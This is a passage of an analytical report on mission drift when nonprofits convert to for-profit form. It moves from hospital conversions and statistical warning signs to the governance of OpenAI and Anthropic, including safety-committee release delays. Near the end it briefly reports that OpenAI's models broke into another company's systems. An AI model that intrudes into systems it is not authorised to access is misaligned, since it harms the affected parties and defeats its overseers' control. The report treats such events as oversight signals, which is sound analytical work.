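Difference-in-differences cannot detect drift that both groups share. In the invented example, the method subtracts the comparison hospitals' fall of 0.3 points as background. That is correct if the fall happened because more people had insurance. But if those hospitals were also putting money ahead of mission, the converted hospital drifted by 0.9 points, and the estimate includes only two-thirds of that.

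Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied how hospitals responded to a change in public financing that was meant to improve care for the poor. Private nonprofits responded to the money as strongly as for-profit hospitals did, and Duggan concluded that they were no more altruistic. Only government hospitals behaved differently, which he attributes to their soft budget constraint, meaning that somebody else bears their losses and may take their gains.

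*Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan's follow-up study of California, found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded more strongly to an incentive to treat Medicaid patients than other nonprofits did. Duggan thinks competition is the likely reason. Sloan also notes research suggesting that other hospitals copy the profit-seeking behaviour of their for-profit competitors. A converted hospital's neighbours may therefore be the worst comparison group, since the conversion may change them too. A second comparison group, from areas with few for-profits, would help show whether this had happened.

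*The Convergence Between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States* (David, 2009) documents a longer trend in hospital size. In 1960 the average nonprofit hospital had more than three times as many beds as the average for-profit, and by 2000 it had only 32% more. This convergence in size does not show that nonprofits became less generous with charity care. In David's model, all hospitals have the same goals and choose whichever legal form suits their circumstances. If he is right, conversion is partly a response to pressures that also affect hospitals that do not convert, which complicates the study of conversions.

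David also found that the convergence came mainly from hospitals opening, closing and switching ownership, rather than from existing hospitals growing or shrinking. A group's average charity care can also change because its members change. Suppose three nonprofits give 5%, 4% and 2% of their expenses in charity care, and the one giving 2% converts. The nonprofit average rises from 3.7% to 4.5%, though no hospital has changed what it gives. A comparison group should therefore contain the same hospitals from start to finish.

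The comparison group is still useful, but a regulator should look at both figures. The −0.6 estimates the effect of the conversion, and the −0.9 is the change that patients at the hospital experienced.

### False alarms

Even a good warning sign will sometimes appear at a sound organisation. The share of these signs that are false alarms depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common drift is. The table shows what to expect among 1,000 organisations if 20% of them drift and a sign appears at 70% of those and at 30% of the rest.

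| What an observer sees | Drifting | Not drifting | Chance of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, with no other checked | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Two independent signals, both present | 98 | 72 | 58% |
| Two linked signals, both present | 112 | 144 | 44% |
| Two independent signals, only the first present | 42 | 168 | 20% |

The signal is more than twice as common at drifting organisations as at sound ones, but an organisation that shows it is still probably sound, because sound organisations outnumber drifting ones four to one. If only 5% of organisations drifted, there would be an 11% chance that an organisation showing the signal was drifting.

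Suppose two signals are independent, meaning that among drifting organisations, and separately among sound ones, those that show the first signal are no more likely to show the second. Then 70% of the 140 drifting organisations with the first signal also show the second, or 98, as do 30% of the 240 sound organisations with the first signal, or 72. Of the 170 organisations that show both signals, 98 are drifting, or 58%.

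Real signals often share a cause. A hospital that is losing patients may cut both its wage bill and its charity care without any change of purpose. The linked row assumes that, among organisations showing the first signal, 80% of the drifting ones and 60% of the sound ones also show the second. Seeing both then implies only a 44% chance of drift. If two signals always appear together, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 37%. Rising margins and falling wages come close to this, because a lower wage bill automatically raises the margin.

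With these numbers, one signal present and one absent leave the chance of drift at its original 20%, as the last row shows. If there were ten independent signals, a sound organisation would show three on average and would have a 97% chance of showing at least one. A critic who looks for enough warning signs will probably find some even in a sound organisation, so an honest assessment has to count the signs that did not appear.

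Error rates for warning signs are hard to estimate. Campaigners' lists of HMOs sold too cheaply can help estimate how often a bad deal had a warning sign, but estimating false alarms requires data on good deals too. Error rates are easier to estimate for financial crises, because economists have decades of figures from calm countries as well as troubled ones. Aldasoro and colleagues show that in Britain, a warning triggered when the ratio of credit to GDP rose 9 percentage points above its long-run trend would have caught the crises of 1991 and 2007, with some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 points would have missed the 2007 crisis, and one below 9 would only have added false alarms.

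### What a signal should set off

How strong the evidence must be depends on the action being considered. An unnecessary inquiry wastes some staff time, while halting a sound sale may lead a hospital to close. If C is the harm from acting when there is no drift and B is the benefit of acting when there is, acting is worthwhile when the probability of drift is above C ÷ (C + B).

Suppose an inquiry saves nine times as much when there is drift as it wastes when there is none. It is then worthwhile if the chance of drift is above 10%, and in the invented example one signal is enough to reach that. A halt that does as much damage when it is wrong as it prevents when it is right needs a chance above 50%, which two independent signals would reach and two linked ones would not. But a sale is very hard to undo. If letting a bad one through does twice the harm of blocking a good one, the threshold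 for a halt drops to one in three, and a single signal is enough.

Compulsory disclosure is a stronger response than an inquiry and a weaker one than a halt. It suits signals that often have an innocent explanation, because a sound organisation can usually give it. For example, a hospital whose charity care fell because more of its patients had insurance can publish the number of uninsured patients it treated each year. The response should also fit the suspected fault. Sloan suggests that if hospitals misreport patients' illnesses to raise their payments, regulators should police the reporting directly instead of blocking conversions.

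Officials can decide in advance how to respond to a warning sign, as bank regulators have done. A 2010 international agreement uses the gap between credit and its trend as the trigger for making banks hold extra capital. Steward's conditions contained no such trigger, so nobody was obliged to act when Steward's cash fell.

### Managing to the measure

Once a number triggers unpleasant consequences, the organisation has a reason to manage the number. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target. The financing change that Duggan studied illustrates the broader problem. Hospitals responded to the incentive and public medical spending rose significantly, but the health of poor patients did not improve.

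A standard can weaken while its headline figure stays the same, as happened in Texas. A 1993 state law required nonprofit hospitals to spend at least 4% of net patient revenue on charity care, but in 1995 the legislature let them deduct bad debt when calculating that revenue (Kennedy, Burney and colleagues, 2010, *Do non-profit hospitals provide more charity care*). A hospital with $100 million of revenue and $10 million of bad debt would have owed $4 million under the old rule and $3.6 million under the new one, a drop that someone tracking only the 4% figure would have missed.

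The Texas minimum is also too low to give much warning. The Texas Hospital Association's *2026 Charity Care Explainer* (2026) reports that in 2024 the state's nonprofits exceeded the 4% standard by $3.4 billion, or 162%, counting both charity care and losses on government programmes for the poor. If these industry figures are right, the hospitals as a group could cut this care by about 60% before falling below the standard. A minimum can stop the worst conduct, but to detect drift a regulator needs to track how far each hospital moves from its baseline.

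David objects to such targets for a different reason. Nonprofit hospitals also affect local prices and how much care is available, so pressing them to spend more on whatever counts as community benefit may leave patients worse off overall. His argument rests on a theoretical model, but it is a fair warning against treating the measurable part of a mission as the whole.

The best defence is to use measures that relabelling cannot easily improve together, such as charity care and bad debt. Auditors should also sample cases at random, so that the organisation cannot predict which ones they will check. It seems better to publish the exact threshold and vary the audits, because if the regulator kept the threshold secret, the public could not tell whether officials had ignored it.

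### When there are only two or three organisations

All of these methods become weaker when few organisations have changed, as with AI developers. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated comparing a few units that had undergone some change ("treated" units) with 100 that had not. The change had no effect, so a standard test at the 5% level should have given a false positive about 5% of the time.

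| Treated units | How often the test reported an effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 15% |

The test fails because it uses differences among the treated units to estimate how much they vary. With only one treated unit, there are no differences to measure, so the formula treats that unit's figure as almost exact, and ordinary luck is mistaken for an effect. Adding more comparison organisations does not help, because there is still only one treated unit.

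Alvarez and colleagues review alternatives that work with a single treated unit but require stronger assumptions. One is to compare its change with those at the comparison organisations. If one AI company restructures, five similar companies do not, and the first then cuts its safety spending by more than any of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. Lowering that probability to one in 20 would take 19 comparison companies, and it would be hard to find that many similar AI developers. Their safety spending would also have to vary about as much as the restructured company's.

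The other approach compares a company with its own past. Its latest quarter would also have a one-in-20 chance of being worse than all of the previous 19, but only if conditions had been stable for nearly five years. AI developers have grown too fast to safely assume that.

Base rates are missing too. With only two British banking crises to test against, a threshold can only have caught none, half or all of them, and one more crisis could change its score considerably. Two AI companies are too few to estimate how often such organisations drift or how often a given signal is a false alarm. The 20%, 70% and 30% above would have to be guesses, and observers who guessed differently could draw different conclusions from the same signal.

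Having few cases matters less when the baseline is a written promise. Steward closed Quincy's hospital three years into a ten-year commitment, and no comparison group was needed to see that. Statistics would help only in judging whether a nonprofit owner would have closed it too.

Detailed case studies can fill some of the gap. Sloan argues that studying how a hospital makes decisions can reveal changes that researchers could otherwise only infer from results, and can provide a check on the statistics. A board minute recording why directors cut a programme may be more informative than several years of spending figures. But he points out that people whose decisions turned out badly seldom want them examined. Outsiders therefore need to secure access to such records before anything goes wrong, while the organisation has little reason to refuse.

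## How far do the health cases carry over to AI organisations?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got some access of this kind from OpenAI in October 2025, when he agreed not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter and keep them informed about the company's operations. Bonta could bargain for this because OpenAI's parent is a charity. Anthropic has never been a charity, so the rules on charitable assets, which produced the large settlements in the health cases, do not apply to it.

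### OpenAI's path from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. The founders expected donations to pay for the research. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, says the cost of computing ended that hope. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

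In 2019 the board moved the work into a for-profit arm that it still controlled. Investors could earn up to a fixed but high multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. According to Ebrahim in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, Microsoft first invested $1 billion with a limit of 100 times its money, so it could have taken out $100 billion before the limit applied.

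The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was tested hardest in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a more ordinary company structure. OpenAI then proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

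OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and its profit caps ended. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Microsoft has about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

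The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained very similar commitments. Her review took more than a year, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

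These terms are better than most hospital conditions in that they have no end date. California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. However, the Foundation's powers last only as long as it keeps its special shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Rhode Island's officials, by contrast, have 180 days to review a hospital sale and can refuse it.

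The terms also specify who makes decisions, but they set no amounts. OpenAI did not promise a minimum budget for safety research, whereas Vanguard had to invest a fixed sum in Detroit's hospitals. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", on which directors must put profit aside. If OpenAI shortened a model's testing because a rival was about to launch, its directors could treat that as a commercial decision. The hospital cases suggest that disputes will first arise over wording like this.

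Not For Private Gain, a critic of the original plan, took a similar view. It counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

### How Anthropic is governed

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC, and its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes a "novel" structure with two special shares that carry no claim on profits.

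The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of them. The Trust's share generally lets it elect and remove a group of directors that forms a majority of the board. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and four were filled in October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. The trustees choose their own successors.

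Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other special share through a jointly owned company. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, however many ordinary shares exist. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The founders' ordinary shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company, so their voting power is about five times their financial stake. The special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days.

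The listing changed how the board is chosen. In the table, the description of the earlier arrangement comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and the description of the new one comes from *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026).

| Who chooses the director | Seats before the listing | Seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
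| The Trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| The Trust, with the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control | 0 | 1 |
| Other shareholders | 3 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

The Trust's majority now depends on a director whom the founders can probably block. This may be a smaller change than it seems because, as loops points out, an unpublished voting agreement could already have restricted the Trust's choices.

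In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) describe a "kill switch" that allowed a large majority of investors to remove the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule it. If both are right, the power to overrule the Trust has passed from investors to insiders. That may protect the mission from shareholders, but it makes the mission more dependent on the founders' judgement.

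Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At the first day's closing price, the shares were worth about $82 billion, more than six times what the conversion foundations held in total in 1999. But Anthropic did this by choice, whereas in the health cases it was a legal duty.

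### What the law requires of a PBC

The directors of an ordinary company may have to accept a very high bid even if they think the buyer will harm the public. PBC directors have more freedom. Delaware law tells them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter, but it does not say how much weight to give each. A court will generally accept the balance if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a sensible person could approve the decision.

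The reporting duty is also light. Unless a company's charter or bylaws require more, Delaware's statute requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, not the annual report to shareholders and the public that Ebrahim describes. OpenAI must report to the public every year under its agreement with California.

Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, they must own at least 2% of the shares between them. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, or about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first day's close. The listing therefore made it much easier to find someone who could sue Anthropic. But shareholders are more likely to complain about lost profits than about a neglected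 mission. ProMarket goes a little further and describes a typical Delaware PBC as accountable only to its own board on whether it serves the public.

OpenAI's parent is a charity, so an attorney general can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect its purpose. California can also enforce its agreement in a San Francisco court. Anthropic has no equivalent overseer, so its mission depends mainly on the Trust and the founders.

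### Critics' comparison with the health conversions

Advocates compared OpenAI with the health conversions before the final deal. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had urged the attorneys general to investigate OpenAI after the 2023 firing, and named Blue Cross of California as the precedent for his approach. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to act (*Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). Richard Tate, who heads the California Wellness Foundation, signed the petition, according to the Economic Security Project. His foundation exists because regulators made Health Net pay for its conversion.

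OpenAI's lawyers replied that the comparison "misses the mark" because the nonprofit was not converting. They said it would keep control and its shares would make it potentially the best-resourced charity in history. They added that the California statute behind the health cases covers nonprofits that run health facilities. They were right about the plan as it stood in May 2025, but the petition had criticised the earlier plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control. OpenAI had dropped that plan only ten days before its lawyers wrote.

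Blue Cross of California made much the same argument about WellPoint in 1992. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to that deal than to a hospital sale, because both nonprofits put their main business into a company with outside investors and kept the power to choose its directors. The state later decided that the WellPoint deal had failed to protect charitable assets. That is a good reason to look at more than whether a deal is called a "conversion", but it does not show that OpenAI's deal failed too.

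Blue Cross kept about 80% of WellPoint's shares, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has 26% of OpenAI's. Ebrahim makes a similar contrast with Health Net, whose foundation received 80% of the equity, and says that OpenAI's nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. This confuses ownership with control, because the Foundation chooses every director whatever its share of the profits. Its smaller share doesn't prove that it got a bad deal either, since Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024, while Health Net's managers paid $1.5 million for their 20% of the company.

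A more useful question is whether 26% was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim on all profits above the caps. Moelis examined the deal for Delaware, but California's agreement relies on information from OpenAI and its advisers, including their assurance that the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

Who chooses the directors matters as much as the right to choose them. At WellPoint, most of the proposed directors came from Blue Cross itself. When Ebrahim wrote in early 2026, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described the two as "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles" in comments to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

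The overlap is less worrying than WellPoint's, because a majority of the company's directors must be independent of management. Still, someone who approves a product launch as a company director is poorly placed to object to it as a Foundation director. The agreement requires people who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps to provide it.

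### Where the comparison weakens

The table compares both companies with the health conversions.

| | Hospitals and insurers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the nonprofit | Usually gave up the business and left a foundation | Keeps control and 26% of the shares | Never had a nonprofit parent |
| Intended beneficiaries | Patients or customers, mostly in one region | All of humanity | Humanity, over the long term |
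| Required reports on the mission | Standard annual figures on care and costs | Annual public report, with no set measures | Statement to shareholders every two years |
| Main public overseer | State officials, often with earlier cases to draw on | Two attorneys general with no similar AI case to draw on | None for the mission, though securities regulators oversee its disclosures |
| Scale of capital | $1.5 billion for Mission Health | $41 billion from one investor, SoftBank | $81.3 billion in one share sale |
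| Likely harm | Mostly local, sometimes reversible | Possibly global and permanent | Possibly global and permanent |

When Mission's cancer pharmacy closed, patients knew what they had lost and protested. A mission to benefit all of humanity has no specific group of beneficiaries who would notice such a loss, and Delaware's attorney general legally represents everyone on Earth. Violations of such a broad purpose are also hard to recognise, because a company can argue that faster releases, slower releases, free products and expensive ones all benefit humanity. A hospital cannot plausibly claim that turning away uninsured patients is charity care.

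The lack of comparable data is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the health research directly to AI organisations. Economists could measure the effect of a conversion because thousands of hospitals had counted the same things for years. Hospitals must report uncompensated care in a standard form whether it rises or falls. OpenAI's public reports must "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", which assumes that there is progress to report.

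Specific law helps regulators more than experience does. California's regulators had plenty of experience when Health Net's managers nearly bought the company for too little. Rhode Island's law lists what its attorney general must check in a hospital sale, but nobody has written such a list for AI companies. Bonta and Jennings had to rely mainly on general charity law in their negotiations, which makes the number of concessions they won more impressive.

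OpenAI's need for capital is also harder to judge than a hospital's or insurer's. CareFirst wanted money mainly to grow, so regulators could reasonably ask why its mission required growth. OpenAI's charter says it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society, which makes growth part of the mission. If the charter is right, refusing investors would be a failure of mission, but if it is wrong, OpenAI could keep using it to justify raising more money. The health cases can't show whether the charter is right, but they do suggest asking what each sum is for.

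Anthropic is far from the financial distress that came before most hospital conversions. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, and Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand. But he also estimates that it has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, which could make it hard to resist investors' wishes. Lévesque argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve conflicts in favour of profit despite their different legal forms. Duggan similarly found that nonprofit hospitals pursued public money as eagerly as for-profit ones. But three companies are too few to show that legal form makes no difference.

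AI companies also depend on staff who can leave together, which may weaken a board's formal powers. A hospital board that rejects a buyer still has the building. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman in 2023, but it could not make the decision last when it faced losing almost all the company's staff. The petitioners attributed the employees' support for Altman to their financial stakes, a claim that OpenAI's lawyers called outrageous.

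Fried and Reiter think this is a general danger of giving mission guardians power over investors. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territory. Its owner, Unilever, responded by giving the local licensee permanent rights to sell there. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that OpenAI's 2023 board similarly "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". He may be right about the result, but the problem may have been how the directors used their power rather than the fact that they had it. Only three companies have tried such an arrangement, so it is hard to know.

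The most important difference for early warning is that some harm from AI can't be reversed. California could still recover charity's share of Blue Cross years after approving the deal, because a company can pay money late. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo serious damage that somebody has already done with it. By the same reasoning as for hospital sales, this justifies acting on weaker evidence. Some evidence is still too weak to act on, because halting a safe model also does harm, and courts already handle much of the kind of harm that people now blame on AI products.

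### Musk v. Altman and the cost of noticing late

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He also asked Bonta to let him sue on the state's behalf. According to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Bonta refused in April 2025 because Musk had not shown that such a suit would benefit the public and seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered about $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

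The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why gradual drift is hard to challenge in court. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, five years before he sued, but the profit caps and the nonprofit's control gave some reassurance at the time. A plaintiff may not have enough proof of harm until the deadline to sue has passed. Musk said OpenAI's leaders had deceived him, while OpenAI said he had known about its plans and sued because he could not control the company.

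Musk lost because he sued too late, but the deadline he missed does not necessarily apply to the state. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable property. Bonta also reserved his rights in the 2025 agreement, and his promise not to object depends on the accuracy of the information OpenAI gave him. The Economic Security Project reported that a coalition has since asked him to revisit the agreement, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit.

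A later claim that OpenAI had broken the 2025 terms would be easier to date than Musk's, because the promises are now in writing. Fried expects that if the terms make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to change them. Such a request would be an early sign of pressure on the mission, as Steward's request was at Quincy, and it would come while the state could still refuse.

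## Which signals in governance and money can be measured at AI companies?

A request to loosen the 2025 terms would be easy to recognise, but OpenAI may make one only after years of growing pressure. Several other signals are available now, mostly about OpenAI, because its parent is a charity that files public tax returns and has made written promises to two attorneys general. Anthropic's prospectus shows who controls the company but contains less information about the other signals.

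| Signal | Public source | Baseline | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission wording | OpenAI's charity tax returns | "Safe" or "safely" in every return for 2016–2023 | Neither word in the mission line for 2024 |
| Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board | Company announcements | One in October 2025 | Two of 11 in September 2026 |
| Staff assigned to oversight | Announcements and testimony | One employee of any kind in 2024 | None publicly known in September 2026 |
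| Formal delays of a release | Court testimony | No earlier count | Two by May 2026 |
| Insiders' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI | Court filings | The nonprofit reported no insider dealings of its own in 2024 | Over $2 billion for Sam Altman alone in May 2026 |
| Who can override Anthropic's trust | Company documents and prospectus | A large majority of shareholders in 2023 | Founders and employees together in October 2026 |
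| Foundation grants | Tax returns | $7.6 million in 2024 | $41 million in 2025 |
| Annual mission report | OpenAI's publications | No duty before October 2025 | First report due about October 2026 |

### Mission wording

American charities describe their mission in a line or two of Form 990, their annual tax return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and sets out six different wordings. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a promise to share its plans and capabilities openly. In 2021 "advance digital intelligence" became "build general-purpose artificial intelligence". In its return for 2024, OpenAI replaced the whole statement with one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

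Most of the attention went to the removal of "safely". Gioino writes that every earlier return contained the word, but in her own list it first appears in the return for 2022. Before that, OpenAI wrote of "safe AI technology". The new sentence also left out "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which every earlier edit had kept. This omission arguably matters more to anyone worried about investors, since in 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that it adopt a more ordinary company structure.

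If the change in the mission statement is a false alarm, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was only tidying the wording. Its 2018 charter already used almost the same sentence as the new wording, and the company describes the change as a rephrasing that serves the same goal. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave the mission in the same words as the return, so the wording has at least been stable since.

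Ebrahim, who first noticed the change, has written that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions it. The wording has some legal weight because OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues. But a court could easily conclude that an AI system that harms people does not benefit all of humanity, so the change may have little practical effect.

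In the health precedent, the Blue Cross plan amended its articles to become a for-profit company before it issued any stock. OpenAI's tax return came too late to serve as a warning, because Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. The company's charter is a better place to look for early changes in mission wording, and the company cannot change it without the Foundation's written approval.

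A company can also drop its legal commitment to a public benefit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had given up its public-benefit status in Nevada in May 2024. The state's records showed the change, but the press didn't report it for more than a year. Because the status imposes light duties, losing it may make little difference to how a company behaves. But a company also saves little by giving it up, which makes the decision harder to explain as a routine administrative change.

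### Directors who sit on one board

When OpenAI restructured, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The 2025 agreements required a second such director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. On 9 September it named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the Foundation's board.

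*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment from October 2026, calls this the bare minimum, done at the last minute. It was the minimum, but about seven weeks remained before the deadline. The more serious criticism is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation would need to appoint eight more independent directors before those who sit only on its board outnumbered the shared ones.

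The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that California's health conversions in the 1990s produced foundations that were each governed separately from the company that generated their money. WellPoint, which had shared directors, is the closer precedent for OpenAI.

Overlap between the boards can help oversight, because a director who attends the company's meetings knows what it is planning, while a separate board relies on what managers choose to pass on. Mission Health's monitor had that problem when the hospital withheld records. OpenAI's terms partly solve it by giving Kolter the right to observe the company's board. The number of Safety and Security Committee members who sit only on the Foundation's board would therefore be more informative than total overlap, because the committee is the body that can stop a release.

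A count of "independent" directors is even easier to misread. OpenAI counted eight of nine directors as independent in its 2024 return. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates, looked at the ten directors in office in early September 2026. Only Altman was employed by OpenAI, so nine were independent on a narrow definition. But the group found that six, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, which left only four independent on a stricter test. Vélez and Vince, for example, run banks that are OpenAI customers. Under the agreements, the company's own board decides which outside interests count against a director's independence.

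### Staff for oversight

The nonprofit had one employee in 2024, according to its tax return. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to work on grants. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had no chief executive in early September, and the members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors.

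Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and it would be odd for the nonprofit to duplicate the company's laboratories. But if he thinks of the nonprofit, which holds the veto, mainly as a source of grants, it is less likely to hire people who can question the company's evidence.

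The most likely cause of a false alarm here is that people who are not on the Foundation's payroll do the work. The company must provide the Foundation with people and resources at no charge, under an agreement that OpenAI has not published. Some company employees may already prepare material for the committee. That would give the committee expertise, but it would also make the committee depend on people whose pay and promotion the company controls.

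Steward paid $300,000 a year for the monitoring of its Massachusetts hospitals, and that paid for staff who spotted its falling cash. The Foundation could spend $10 million a year on oversight, more than 30 times as much, and use about 0.006% of its assets, so cost can't explain a lack of staff. Knowing how many people work for the committee and who employs them would settle the staffing question.

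### The power to delay a release

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, and that these requests delayed models. He reported no pushback from the company.

This is good evidence that the committee's power is real. A formal veto that nobody has used may not work, as OpenAI's earlier board discovered when it tried to fire Altman. The testimony was also given under oath, which makes it stronger evidence than a press release. But the public learned of the delays only because Musk sued, and OpenAI doesn't routinely publish anything that would reveal a third delay.

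Two delays are also hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. Two in ten would mean it asked for a delay one time in five, while two in 100 would mean it almost always agreed with the company. The length of each delay matters too, since waiting three days for a missing test result affects a company much less than losing a launch date to a rival.

A change in the number of delays can be hard to interpret. A fall to zero could mean that the committee had grown timid, or that the company had learned to bring it safer models. A rise could come from worse models or a stricter chair. At Mission Health, the reported level of compliance changed when the foundation hired a new monitor, even though some of the cuts had been made before then. If Kolter leaves, any change soon afterwards will be just as hard to explain.

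It would help to know what the committee does after something goes wrong. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It said the committee would oversee the investigation, but not whether the committee had heard about earlier, related incidents. Directors can't halt a model over a problem they don't know about, so the dates on which managers told the committee about each incident would be a better measure of its power than the number of delays.

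### Insiders' stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Health Net's managers stood to gain from buying the HMO they ran, whereas the concern at OpenAI is about directors and executives who own stakes in companies that sell to it or buy from it.

*OpenAI Report Card* lists several examples from documents in Musk's lawsuit and related reporting. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, and Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion energy company, was worth about $1.7 billion while OpenAI was discussing buying power from it. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds products on OpenAI's models. Altman's holdings in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI came to more than $2 billion.

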